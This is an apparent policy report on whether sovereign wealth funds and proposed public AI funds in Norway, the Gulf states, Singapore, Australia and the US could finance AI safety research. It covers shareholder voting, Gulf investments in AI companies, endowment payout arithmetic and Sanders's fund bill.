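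NBIM's support for such proposals has fallen overall. It supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, by IPE's count. Fewer proposals reached a vote in 2025, but NBIM's rate of support also fell, from about 34% to 23%. NBIM thought many of the proposals were misdirected or financially unimportant.

Shareholder proposals on AI rarely come close to passing. In 2025, most of those at large American companies won less than 15% of the vote, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). The best result since then was about 27%, at Meta. Alphabet and Meta also have shares with extra votes, which let a minority of owners outvote the rest. Most independent shareholders at both companies voted to abolish this system but lost, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on voting.

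Proposals of this kind are seldom binding, even when they pass. NBIM further limits its influence by refusing to coordinate its votes with other investors or to employ lobbyists. According to its voting record, it also opposes proposals that impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. It would therefore probably oppose a proposal that Alphabet spend a fixed share of its budget on safety research, but would be more likely to support one asking Alphabet to publish how much it spends.

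### The 2026 ethics review

The fund has separate ethical rules that can lead NBIM to sell all its shares in a company. In November 2025 the Storting asked for a review of these rules, after a dispute over the fund's investments in Israel. The ministry suspended new ethical exclusions and appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank. The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026.

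*Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), sets out a committee's main recommendations. An independent Council on Ethics would continue to identify companies that may be seriously breaching ethical standards, but would no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would decide that, normally trying to change a company's behaviour first and selling the shares only if that failed. The committee also recommends letting the fund invest in some nuclear weapons producers based in countries allied with Norway.

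NHH's account contains no recommendation on AI. The proposed changes could still affect AI companies, because one that sold surveillance tools to an abusive government might fall under the general human rights rules. NBIM would then probably talk with the company for some years before selling its shares. The proposals must go through public consultation and then to the Storting. They concern which companies the fund may invest in, so they would not create a new way to pay for research.

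### The universal owner argument

The main financial case for NBIM to support AI safety is that it is a universal owner, an investor so widely diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. If an AI company saved money by testing a model too little, and the model then disrupted banks and power grids, an investor who owned only the AI company might still profit. NBIM would also own part of the banks and power companies, so it would bear some of their losses. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho similarly argue that a diversified investor gains from good regulation of AI.

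NBIM would receive only a small part of the benefit from any research it paid for. It owns on average 1.5% of every listed company, so research costing NOK 2 billion would have to save listed companies about NOK 133 billion before the fund broke even. Other shareholders would get the other 98.5% without paying. Each large investor therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, a problem known as free riding.

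Free riding is less of an obstacle for NBIM than for most investors, because the fund is so large. The shares it owns are worth around NOK 14,000 billion, if they make up 70% of the fund's March value. Research that reduced the chance of a 10% fall in those shares by about 0.14 percentage points, say from 2% to 1.86%, would save the fund about NOK 2 billion on average. NBIM could therefore save more than it spent on the research even if no other investor contributed. The harder problem is that nobody can measure such a small change in the risk, or show that a particular grant caused it.

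NBIM has a fiduciary duty, an obligation to manage the money in its owners' interest. The ministry judges its results against a benchmark, a fixed selection of shares and bonds. If safety research prevented a disaster, it would protect the benchmark as much as the fund, but its cost would reduce only the fund's net return. A grant of NOK 2 billion would therefore look like a loss of 0.01 percentage points in NBIM's results, even if it were an excellent investment. Over the past two decades, NBIM has beaten its benchmark by an average of only 0.12 percentage points a year.

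The mandate leaves some room for the universal owner argument, because it links good long-term returns to sustainable development and well-functioning markets. NBIM's grants for climate research rest on the same reasoning. But in January 2026 an expert council advised the ministry to give enough weight to the fund's financial objective and to be realistic about what responsible investment can achieve. This makes a large, speculative grant less likely.

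NBIM also gains a great deal from AI companies' success. Its twelve largest shareholdings in June 2026 were all in technology companies, together worth NOK 3,761 billion, or about 17% of the fund's value that August. If safety rules reduced those companies' profits, the fund would lose money long before it could see any benefit. There is also a political risk, because slightly more than half of the fund's benchmark is American. The government already worries that other countries may see the fund as an instrument of Norwegian foreign policy, and American politicians might take research critical of American AI companies as proof. Grants from the Research Council would keep the fund further from that dispute.

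### Falling share prices and harmful AI

Tangen's forceful warnings about AI have been about share prices. In August 2026 he told an audience in Arendal to prepare for a sharp fall in the fund's value, and mentioned that shares lost 80% in the crash that began in 1929. He said that companies used to have separate problems, but that a single problem could now hurt many of them at once. A crash could halve the fund's contribution to the state budget.

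AI safety research would do little to prevent such a crash. Share prices could collapse because AI turned out to be less useful or profitable than investors had hoped, in which case very capable systems might pose less danger. Prices could also rise for years while companies released systems that nobody could reliably control. The two dangers overlap if a serious accident leads governments to restrict AI and investors then sell their shares.

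Investors usually protect themselves against a fall in one industry by investing in many others. Norges Bank recommended broad diversification in *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (NBIM, 2026), its reply to the ministry's questions about political risks and the growing weight of a few companies in the fund. Diversification would help much less if AI systems damaged the whole economy, and it does nothing for people harmed in ways that never affect a company's profits.

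The ministry's mandate already requires NBIM to estimate the fund's climate risk by several methods and to test how its investments would fare under different amounts of warming, including 1.5°C. The mandate has no equivalent section on AI. If the ministry added one, NBIM would need better estimates of how AI systems could cause economic damage, and it could pay for that work under its existing research power.

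## The Gulf states' funds

No parliament oversees the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), so a ruler could order a large gift to AI researchers. In Norway, parliament would have to approve such a gift of oil money. The Gulf funds have also gone further into AI than Norway's, by financing data centres and buying shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI while all three were still private. These investments, however, are not the same as funding AI safety research.

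### Who controls the funds

In *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (2026), Roll puts the combined assets of the five most active Gulf funds at about $3.5 trillion, nearly a quarter of the world's sovereign wealth. Two of the main investors in AI are from Abu Dhabi, the emirate that dominates the UAE. One is Mubadala, founded in 2002, which invests in technology, healthcare and energy and often helps run the companies it owns. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, heads the fund. Its managing director, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, also chairs a government office that advises the president on strategy.

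The other is MGX, which specialises in AI. Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 launched it in 2024. Its chairman is another of the president's brothers, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the UAE's national security adviser and, by Roll's account, effectively runs its intelligence services. MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and its first fund attracted $49 billion in commitments.

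The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), founded in 2005, manages more than $580 billion, much of it in large Western companies and expensive property. The governor of Qatar's central bank has headed it since 2023, with one of the emir's brothers as his deputy. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) exists mainly to change the country's economy, and in 2023 it held about 76% of its assets there. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain, the AI company PIF owns.

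All four funds have formal management structures, but Roll thinks they have little real independence from the rulers. A ruler who wanted to fund AI safety could therefore use a fund or the state's other money without changing a law. The UAE and Kuwait have given to an international security project before, the nuclear fuel bank. But a ruler could cancel a five-year grant as easily as he approved it, so a laboratory would be much safer with the money paid in advance.

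### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf investors joined at least five very large fundraising rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. The companies usually announce the total and name the main investors, but rarely disclose how much each one invested.

| Company | Date | Whole round | Gulf investors | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13bn | QIA | Not disclosed |
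| xAI | January 2026 | $20bn | MGX, QIA, Humain | Humain $3bn; others not disclosed |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30bn | MGX, QIA | MGX reportedly hundreds of millions |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122bn | MGX | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65bn | MGX, QIA | Not disclosed |

Most of the money in the largest round came from investors other than the Gulf funds. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each. That leaves about $12 billion from all other investors, including MGX. Shortly before Anthropic's February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be at most about 3% of the final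 total.

xAI did not publish individual amounts, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted. Humain's $3 billion is known from a later announcement. Those shares became SpaceX shares when Musk's rocket company took over xAI, according to Wamda's *HUMAIN takes significant minority stake in xAI through $3 billion Series E* (2026). QIA joined Anthropic's May round too, Zawya reported, although Anthropic did not name it among the significant investors.

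Some of the holdings are older. The March round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, and Mubadala already had a stake in Anthropic by September 2024. MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company listed in November 2026. At the end of the first day's trading, its whole stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

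### Sovereign investment and safety spending

Sovereign wealth funds worldwide made 391 direct investments worth $404 billion in the 18 months to December 2025, George reported for Reuters in July 2026, citing a study by IE University in Spain. The number of deals fell 17% from the university's previous report, while their total value rose 91%. The average deal was worth just over $1 billion, more than six times Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Some of the big investors were outside the Gulf, including Singapore's Temasek, which made 71 deals, more than any other fund.

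About a third of the $404 billion, or roughly $135 billion, went to AI, which is about $90 billion a year. Manifund's table of AI safety funders adds up to $566 million for 2025, so these funds were investing about 160 times as much in AI as the listed funders were giving to AI safety.

This ratio is rough. The study's editor, Javier Capapé, called the deals it tracked "the tip of the iceberg", because funds keep many investments private. The AI total includes data centres as well as the companies that build models, while Manifund's total leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. But the gap is so wide that better figures probably wouldn't close it. Humain's investment in xAI alone exceeded the $1.85 billion that Manifund's funders together expect to give in 2026.

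### What a share buys

When a fund buys new shares in a company, the company's managers decide how to spend the money. Anthropic said in February that its new money would pay for frontier research, product development and infrastructure. In May, Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research first among the expected uses, followed by computing capacity and the expansion of its products. It did not say how much would go to each.

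MGX said the next day that it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (The National, 2026). It then mentioned computing, products and partnerships, in the same order and almost the same words as Anthropic's announcement. The statement is therefore poor evidence that MGX had asked for any safety research.

Computing probably takes far more of the money. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on it. At $15 billion a year, that is about eight times the expected total in Manifund's table. Some of this computing supports safety experiments, but much of it goes to training more capable models and running them for customers.

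Minority shareholders also have little power over a company's research. Anthropic's May round valued the company at $965 billion including the new money, so an investor who put in $1 billion would own about 0.1%. All the investors in that round together bought less than 7%. Even if Anthropic agreed to spend $100 million of an investor's money on interpretability, its total spending on interpretability might not rise, because it could move the same amount of its own money to something else.

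It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have had less to spend without the Gulf funds. When it listed, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it was offering, so others would probably have bought the shares that went to MGX. In 2024, an Emirati investment firm bought existing Anthropic shares from FTX, and that money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

### Whether any investment carried a safety condition

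The companies' announcements of these rounds mention no safety conditions. The contracts are private and could contain some, but an investor who had obtained them would have good reason to publicise them.

Large investors can set conditions. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its $50 billion investment in OpenAI only if the company goes public or reaches a technological milestone. A Gulf fund could make part of its investment depend on outside testing before each major release, or on a minimum budget for safety research. It would need to offer a lot of money, though, because a company with plenty of willing investors could choose one with looser conditions.

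Anthropic had a further reason to avoid such terms with Gulf investors. It wanted their money without giving them any influence over the company.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi money, citing national security, according to NBC New York's *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*. In July 2025, WIRED obtained an internal message in which chief executive Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms for introducing powerful AI.

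Amodei's main argument was that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep building models as good as its rivals' without money from the Middle East, which he thought had $100 billion or more to invest. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he saw a "race to the bottom", in which companies gained an advantage by forming ever closer ties with the region. He thought Anthropic would suffer by holding out alone, because the industry had no common policy. He accepted that the investment would enrich dictators. The Decoder reported that he called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on.

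Amodei intended to limit the harm by accepting only narrow, purely financial investments. He doubted this would be enough, because a company hoping for more money in the next round might find it harder to refuse an investor's other requests. QIA invested within two months and then joined Anthropic's next two rounds. It could therefore have applied the pressure Amodei described, though there is no public evidence that either QIA or MGX did so. Now that Anthropic can sell shares to the public, it depends less on any one investor's goodwill.

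This reasoning doesn't apply well to an independent safety laboratory. Few investors can supply the billions that a frontier AI company needs, but a laboratory that needs $5 million a year can look for it among existing funders. The laboratory would also be more exposed to pressure. If it got half its budget from a Gulf government, it might have to close after losing the next grant.

### Universities and research institutes

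Gulf governments pay for research through their own institutions. Abu Dhabi has the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which develops AI models and other technology. Saudi Arabia has the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). All three already employ researchers, so a ruler could start a safety programme at one of them without first setting up a grantmaking body.

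MBZUAI and the École Polytechnique, a French engineering school, plan joint research at an AI campus in France that MGX is helping to finance. A similar partnership could support safety researchers abroad, although a host university would normally have more say over the work than an outside laboratory would.

Safety is not the main purpose of these institutions, whose governments want national expertise and new industries. A speaker at a Saudi technology conference in 2025 described a goal of building artificial general intelligence by 2050, meaning a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The UAE has avoided strict regulation for fear of discouraging investors.

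In May 2024, TII and G42 joined fourteen other organisations in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to assess severe risks from their models and to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. TII needs some safety expertise to do this properly, but the commitments don't set a minimum budget. No Gulf state was among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024.

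No reliable figure exists for what MBZUAI, TII and KAUST spend on AI safety research. A serious programme would be cheap by the Gulf funds' standards. Spending $20 million a year, twice what Schmidt Sciences gave in 2025, for five years would cost half of one per cent of MGX's gain on Anthropic.

### Why a Gulf state might pay

The Gulf states' oldest motive for investing in AI is to diversify their economies away from oil and gas. A grant for interpretability research would do little to help, because it earns no return and creates few local jobs. If the choice were left to investment staff, they would have no reason to make such a grant.

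Relations with Washington are a stronger reason. The most advanced AI chips come from American companies, and the US government controls their export. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the largest outside the United States. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with a first batch of 18,000 chips. In return, the UAE had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia signed a $600 billion agreement.

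American officials worry that chips sent to the Gulf could reach China, or that Chinese companies could use them remotely. A Gulf government could therefore gain from research on how to prove where chips are and what they are being used for. The same methods might one day help countries check compliance with an agreement on AI, so this is perhaps the area of safety research where Gulf and American interests overlap most.

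The third motive is international standing. Roll describes how the Gulf monarchies use spending on sport and media to build influence abroad. Funding AI safety research could serve the same purpose, and would cost less than a golf league. But a government that pays for prestige may prefer a new building or an annual summit to ten years of salaries for a small research team, so researchers would do well to ask for the salaries first.

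MGX also has a financial reason to care about safety, which is the universal owner argument on a smaller scale. It owns stakes in three competing AI companies and in the data centres they use. If one company caused a serious accident and governments restricted the whole industry, MGX could lose money on all these investments. But it might instead decide that stricter safety rules were a bigger threat to its profits than an accident.

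### Objections to taking the money

The people who control these funds also run security services and governments that repress their critics. Cities in the UAE use the Falcon Eye and Oyoon systems for mass video surveillance, and Saudi Arabia's Absher platform has reinforced men's control over women's travel. Roll warns that foreign investments could give the Gulf monarchies technology that strengthens surveillance and repression, or pass sensitive technology to China and Russia.

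Alignment research could contribute to this problem. A method that makes a model reliably follow its developer's intentions would be as useful to a secret police force as to a hospital. Refusing a grant would not stop a government from using a published method, since anyone can read the paper. The danger is greater if a funder gets unpublished results, a say in recruitment or early access to tools.

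A grantee might also avoid subjects that would embarrass the funder, such as the use of AI to track dissidents, even if nobody forbade the work. This can happen with any dominant funder.

Taking Gulf money can also damage a grantee's reputation. The killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 made some Western companies wary of Saudi money, and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* attacked Anthropic for its change of policy. Anthropic's business survived the criticism easily. A small policy group has more to lose, because officials who distrust its funders can ignore its advice.

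Groups that evaluate AI models would face a broader conflict of interest in taking money from these funds than the one that keeps METR from taking the OpenAI Foundation's money. MGX owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and has invested in xAI, so its money would compromise an evaluator's independence from all three companies. QIA has invested in two of them, so its money would raise nearly the same problem. An evaluator could more plausibly accept a grant from a Gulf university, but the same ruler may ultimately control both the university and the fund.

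### The case for cooperation

Some of these concerns may be exaggerated. Roll concludes that the Gulf funds mostly do not act as direct instruments of foreign policy, and cites scholars who think political investing would harm the returns the rulers depend on. Direct proof of a political motive for a particular investment is rare, but the funds disclose so little about their decisions that outsiders would struggle to find such proof even if it existed.

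Advocates of American cooperation with the Gulf argue that Saudi Arabia and the UAE have the money and energy to build large AI facilities, and will do so with or without the United States. They add that if American companies stay away, Chinese ones may take their place, and that by taking part, the United States can demand protection against model theft, checks on who uses the chips, and independent audits.

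One proposal would have American and Gulf funds invest together in neglected areas of AI security, including tools for outside evaluation and methods of keeping advanced systems under human control. The money would go to young companies in the United States through an office of the Commerce Department. This suits the Gulf funds much better than grants do, because they would own shares and could make a profit. It would do little for non-profits or for research that can't be turned into a product.

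Cooperation also depends on whether the Gulf states keep their side of the bargain. After G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments, journalists reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. Saudi funds have continued to invest in Chinese AI, and the Chinese company Huawei operates a cloud data centre in Saudi Arabia. If the UAE or Saudi Arabia moved closer to China, the United States could lose control of very valuable chips. Joint safety research carries less of this risk, provided the researchers publish their results, because everyone would still have access to them.

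## State investment returns that pay for research

Norway's parliament or a Gulf ruler could send money to AI safety researchers one year and stop the next. Singapore and Australia have rules that make part of the state's investment income available every year, and some of it reaches researchers. Singapore adds the income to its general budget, which pays for research. Australia reserves the income of one fund for medical research. Neither country reserves investment income for AI safety, but Singapore's AI safety institute already runs on public research money, and a government could set up a fund like Australia's for AI safety.

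### How Singapore spends its returns

Three bodies invest Singapore's reserves. GIC is a sovereign wealth fund that manages the government's financial assets, Temasek is a state-owned company that buys stakes in businesses, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore is the central bank. The government may spend up to half of the return it expects these investments to earn in the long run, after inflation. It may also spend up to half of the actual income, such as dividends and interest, from its remaining reserves. In *Net Investment Returns Contribution*, Singapore's Ministry of Finance gives that name to the two amounts combined.

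If the three bodies held S$1,000 billion after subtracting the government's debts, and the expected real return was 4% a year, the government could spend S$20 billion that year, whether markets rose or fell by 15%. Before 2008 the rule covered only actual income. The ministry thought this could tempt investors to favour assets that pay dividends over assets that grow in value, so the government added capital gains and switched to expected returns.

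A government short of money might be tempted to raise the expected rates of return. To prevent this, the boards of the three bodies propose the rates, the ministry checks their methods, and Singapore's president must agree to the rates. If the president and the government cannot settle on a rate, they use the average real return over the past 20 years.

The contribution for the financial year 2026 is S$28.48 billion, or about $22 billion, according to the ministry's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026). That is 17.4% of the government's revenue, more than either personal income tax or the tax on goods and services. Norway depends on its oil fund for a larger share of its budget.

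### From the budget to the safety institute

The returns rule doesn't reserve any money for research, so ministers decide how much to give it. In 2026 they put S$5 billion into the National Research Fund, up from S$1.5 billion the year before. The fund expects to spend S$1.31 billion in 2026. At that rate the payment could cover almost four years of spending, which gives researchers some protection if a later budget is tight.

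INTHEBLACK, an accountancy magazine, lists S$37 billion for research and development among the main figures in Singapore's 2026 budget. Public AI research gets a small part of the country's research money. The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026) puts that part at roughly S$1 billion over five years, after more than S$500 million between 2019 and 2023. The National Research Foundation, a government agency, administers the research plans that supply this money.

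The foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, gave S$50 million (about $39 million) to set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The grant began in October 2022, and the government later made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute. The grant is less than 0.2% of one year's investment contribution. If investment returns pay for the same share of every public programme, they supplied about S$9 million of the grant.

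The grant was also for much more than AI safety. When the government announced the centre in June 2022, the Singapore Economic Development Board said it would work on privacy protection, trusted data sharing and digital identity. The centre still has to train 100 researchers in "digital trust" and help companies develop products. Counting the full S$50 million as AI safety funding would therefore overstate Singapore's contribution, but nobody has published how much of it goes to AI safety.

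The safety work consists mostly of testing. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, its staff worked with South Korea's institute to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks. They also worked with Canada's institute to examine whether a model grades other models' answers consistently across languages, and they study people's emotional dependence on AI. This work is useful, and few other groups are likely to test models in South-East Asian languages. The institute does not list alignment or interpretability among its areas of work.

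IMDA is responsible for the institute's policy and for building up Singapore's digital economy. If a test embarrassed a company that Singapore hoped to attract, IMDA would have a reason to play down the result. The university's involvement gives researchers some protection from that pressure, but IMDA also helps pay for the centre.

GIC and Temasek are much closer to the AI companies than the institute is. GIC and the American investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion fundraising round in February 2026. Ministers would find it hard to use such deals to promote safety, because the government has little say in them. The Star's *Singapore defends GIC, Temasek returns as reasonable* (2026) reports that the government does not intervene in Temasek's individual investments. The government works with GIC's board to see that the fund meets its mandate. Temasek has already had a fashionable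 technology investment fail. It wrote off $275 million in FTX and cut its senior executives' pay. FTX's collapse also cost AI safety researchers their grants.

Temasek also has a charitable arm, Temasek Trust. A grant from the charity would not have to go through the budget or meet the investment mandate, so researchers may have a better chance there than by asking Temasek to attach a condition to its next AI deal.

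### Australia's Medical Research Future Fund

Australian medical research has something closer to guaranteed funding. Parliament created the Medical Research Future Fund in August 2015, and the government paid in A$20 billion over the next five years, most of it from savings in the health budget. By the end of 2025 the fund had earned A$9.1 billion and paid out A$3.8 billion, leaving A$25.3 billion, according to the Australian Department of Finance.

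Several bodies share control of the money. The Future Fund Board of Guardians, which also manages Australia's main sovereign wealth fund, invests the capital and sets the maximum the government may withdraw each year, but does not choose research projects. An independent advisory board sets a research strategy and priorities. The health minister then requests money within the annual limit, and the finance minister releases it. Ministers cannot use the capital to fill a gap in the budget.

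When the Board of Guardians sets the limit, it must try to preserve the A$20 billion over the long term and avoid large changes from year to year. The fund has earned an average of 5.3% a year, well above its target, though it made almost nothing in 2019–20 and 2021–22.

The rule does not adjust for inflation. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, A$20 billion in 20 years will buy what about A$12 billion buys now. Singapore avoids this problem by basing its limit on returns after inflation.

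Ministers have nevertheless spent much less than the board allowed:

| Financial year | Maximum | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | A$870m | A$650m |
| 2024–25 | A$973m | A$650m |
| 2025–26 | A$1,055m | A$650m (planned) |

Over the three years, that leaves about A$950 million unused. The limit for 2026–27 is higher, at A$1.1 billion. The Parliamentary Budget Office (2025), which estimates the cost of policies for members of parliament, calculated that the government could withdraw about A$1.4 billion a year for ten years and leave the balance roughly unchanged. With withdrawals of A$650 million a year, it expected the fund to grow from A$24.1 billion to A$35.4 billion by 2035–36.

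Earmarking has stopped Australian ministers from spending this money on anything but research, but it hasn't made them spend it. They may be keeping the payouts down when the budget is tight, as they would with any other public spending. In May 2026 the government promised to raise them to A$1 billion a year by 2030–31, according to Hawker Britton's *National Health and Medical Research Strategy 2026-2036* (2026). Anyone designing a similar fund for AI safety should ask for a minimum payout as well as a maximum.

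Earmarked money can also replace ordinary funding. The Australian Government (2026) said in an official letter that it gives medical researchers around A$1 billion a year through another body, the National Health and Medical Research Council. If ministers cut that by A$100 million whenever the fund paid A$100 million more, researchers would gain nothing. An AI safety fund would face the same risk, although most governments have little AI safety spending to cut.

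The law limits the medical fund to medical research and innovation. The fund could probably pay to test an AI system that reads X-rays, but not to study whether a general-purpose model deceives its developers. Australia supports some alignment research separately, through joint grants with the UK.

### An endowment for AI safety

The capital an endowment needs is the yearly payment divided by the payout rate. To provide $100 million a year for AI safety, a government would need $3.33 billion at a 3% payout or $2.5 billion at 4%. Australia currently pays out about 2.6% of its medical fund each year, a rate that would require $3.9 billion.

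The lower payout costs more at the start, but the yearly payment keeps more of its value. If the endowment earns 5.3% a year, as the Australian fund has, and inflation is 2.5%, then at a 3% payout the capital grows by 2.3% a year, which almost keeps up with prices. At a 4% payout it grows by only 1.3%, and after 20 years the yearly payment buys about a fifth less research than at the start.

About an eighth of one per cent of Norway's oil fund is $2.5 billion. That is more than all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026, but investing it would produce a yearly income of only about the amount in Macroscopic's row. A government that could find the money would have to decide whether to keep the capital permanently invested. If it spent the capital over 15 years instead, the same $2.5 billion at the same return would provide about $246 million a year.

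That seems the better plan for anyone who expects the most dangerous period of AI development to come soon. Coefficient is hurrying to spend for much the same reason. A permanent endowment spends at most 4 cents of every dollar in its first year, and its payments may also start slowly. The Australian fund paid nothing in 2017–18, its third financial year, and first paid more than A$500 million in a year in 2020–21.

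With a permanent endowment, a university could create professorships and a laboratory could offer researchers jobs that do not depend on the next grant. Very few AI safety organisations can do that now.

### Sanders's plan for half of the AI companies

American politicians have recently proposed much larger public funds, which would hold shares in AI companies. On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. It would place a one-time tax, paid in new shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, which would then own half of the company.

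The bill covers companies that train large AI models, make AI chips, run AI data centres or build advanced robots. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion.

Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. On $7 trillion that is about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Under the bill, the money would go to direct payments and to giving everyone a decent standard of living, including health care, education, housing and a healthy and habitable environment. The bill does not list AI safety research. Congress could try to fund it as part of the environmental provision, but opponents could easily argue against that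 reading.

The omission matters because an AI safety programme of $100 million a year would take only about 30 cents from each person's $1,000. But once people expect a payment, politicians may find it hard to divert even a little of it to research. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.

The source of the $350 billion in cash is also unclear. The bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so dividends are the obvious source. But in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026), Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, describes AI companies as "cash-hungry, with uncertain prospects". The first payments could be far smaller than $1,000, or Congress might have to find the money elsewhere.

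The fund's votes could do more for safety research than its income. A seven-member commission would control half the votes in each company, including half of any special class of shares that gives founders extra power. It would also appoint as many directors as those shares allowed. The directors would have to promote public safety, among other goals, and shareholders could not sue them for putting it ahead of profit. If they persuaded Anthropic to set aside 1% of its computing budget for safety experiments, that would be worth at least $150 million a year at its spring 2026 spending rate. But the research would happen inside the company, so it would do little to support independent laboratories.

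The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require one member of the commission to have experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems. A summary of the bill describes this seat as representing AI safety expertise, but a former AI executive with no background in safety could qualify after two years away from the industry.

Roll Call (2026), which covers Congress, judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled both chambers. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders will then have to reintroduce it. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans thought AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to such a fund.

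### OpenAI's public wealth fund

AI companies have made similar but milder proposals. OpenAI recommended a public wealth fund in its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that OpenAI's fund would give every citizen, including those who own no investments, a share in economic growth from AI. The returns could go directly to citizens, so researchers would benefit only if lawmakers reserved part of the money for them.

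OpenAI offered fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 alongside the paper, for work on its policy ideas. These small grants come from the company itself, not from the income of a public fund.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to the US government (summarised in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March fundraising round, 5% of OpenAI would be worth almost $43 billion. The government could fund the endowment described above with 0.3% to 0.4% of OpenAI, provided it could sell the shares at that price and invest the money in a wider range of assets. If it kept the shares, safety researchers' income would depend on OpenAI's success.

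The Trump administration is already buying stakes in companies without setting up a fund. By July 2026 it had made 30 investments worth $27 billion in industries such as defence, energy and semiconductors. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counted stakes in 40 companies by November. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support buying AI shares too. Schena points out that income from these holdings returns to the government with no set purpose, and he knows of no rule that would direct it to repairing harm from AI. A stake in OpenAI would therefore not give AI safety a stronger claim to federal money than it has today.

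### Would a government that owns AI shares still regulate?

A public fund could do more harm than good if it made governments reluctant to regulate the companies it owned. If Sanders's fund existed and a strict safety law cut the value of AI companies by a tenth, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Politicians would then have to defend a law that had visibly reduced every voter's payment, even though voters could not see the accidents it prevented.

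Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

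A contributor to a discussion among effective altruists, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad for AI safety?*, finds this argument very weak because the American economy already depends so heavily on AI companies that the government has plenty of reason to protect their profits without owning shares. The federal corporate tax rate of 21% supports the point, since the government already stands to gain 21 cents from each extra dollar of taxable profit. Owning 5% of a company would raise that only to about 25 cents, but owning half, as Sanders proposes, would raise it to about 60 cents. The contributor's argument therefore applies much better to Altman's proposal than to Sanders's.

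The contributor also notes that oil funds have not stopped Norway or even the Gulf states from taking the move to clean energy seriously. That comparison is less convincing, because Norway's oil fund invests abroad in thousands of companies, whereas Sanders's fund would own half of a few dozen American ones. Norway's government also owns stakes in its petroleum fields, and the country still produces oil.

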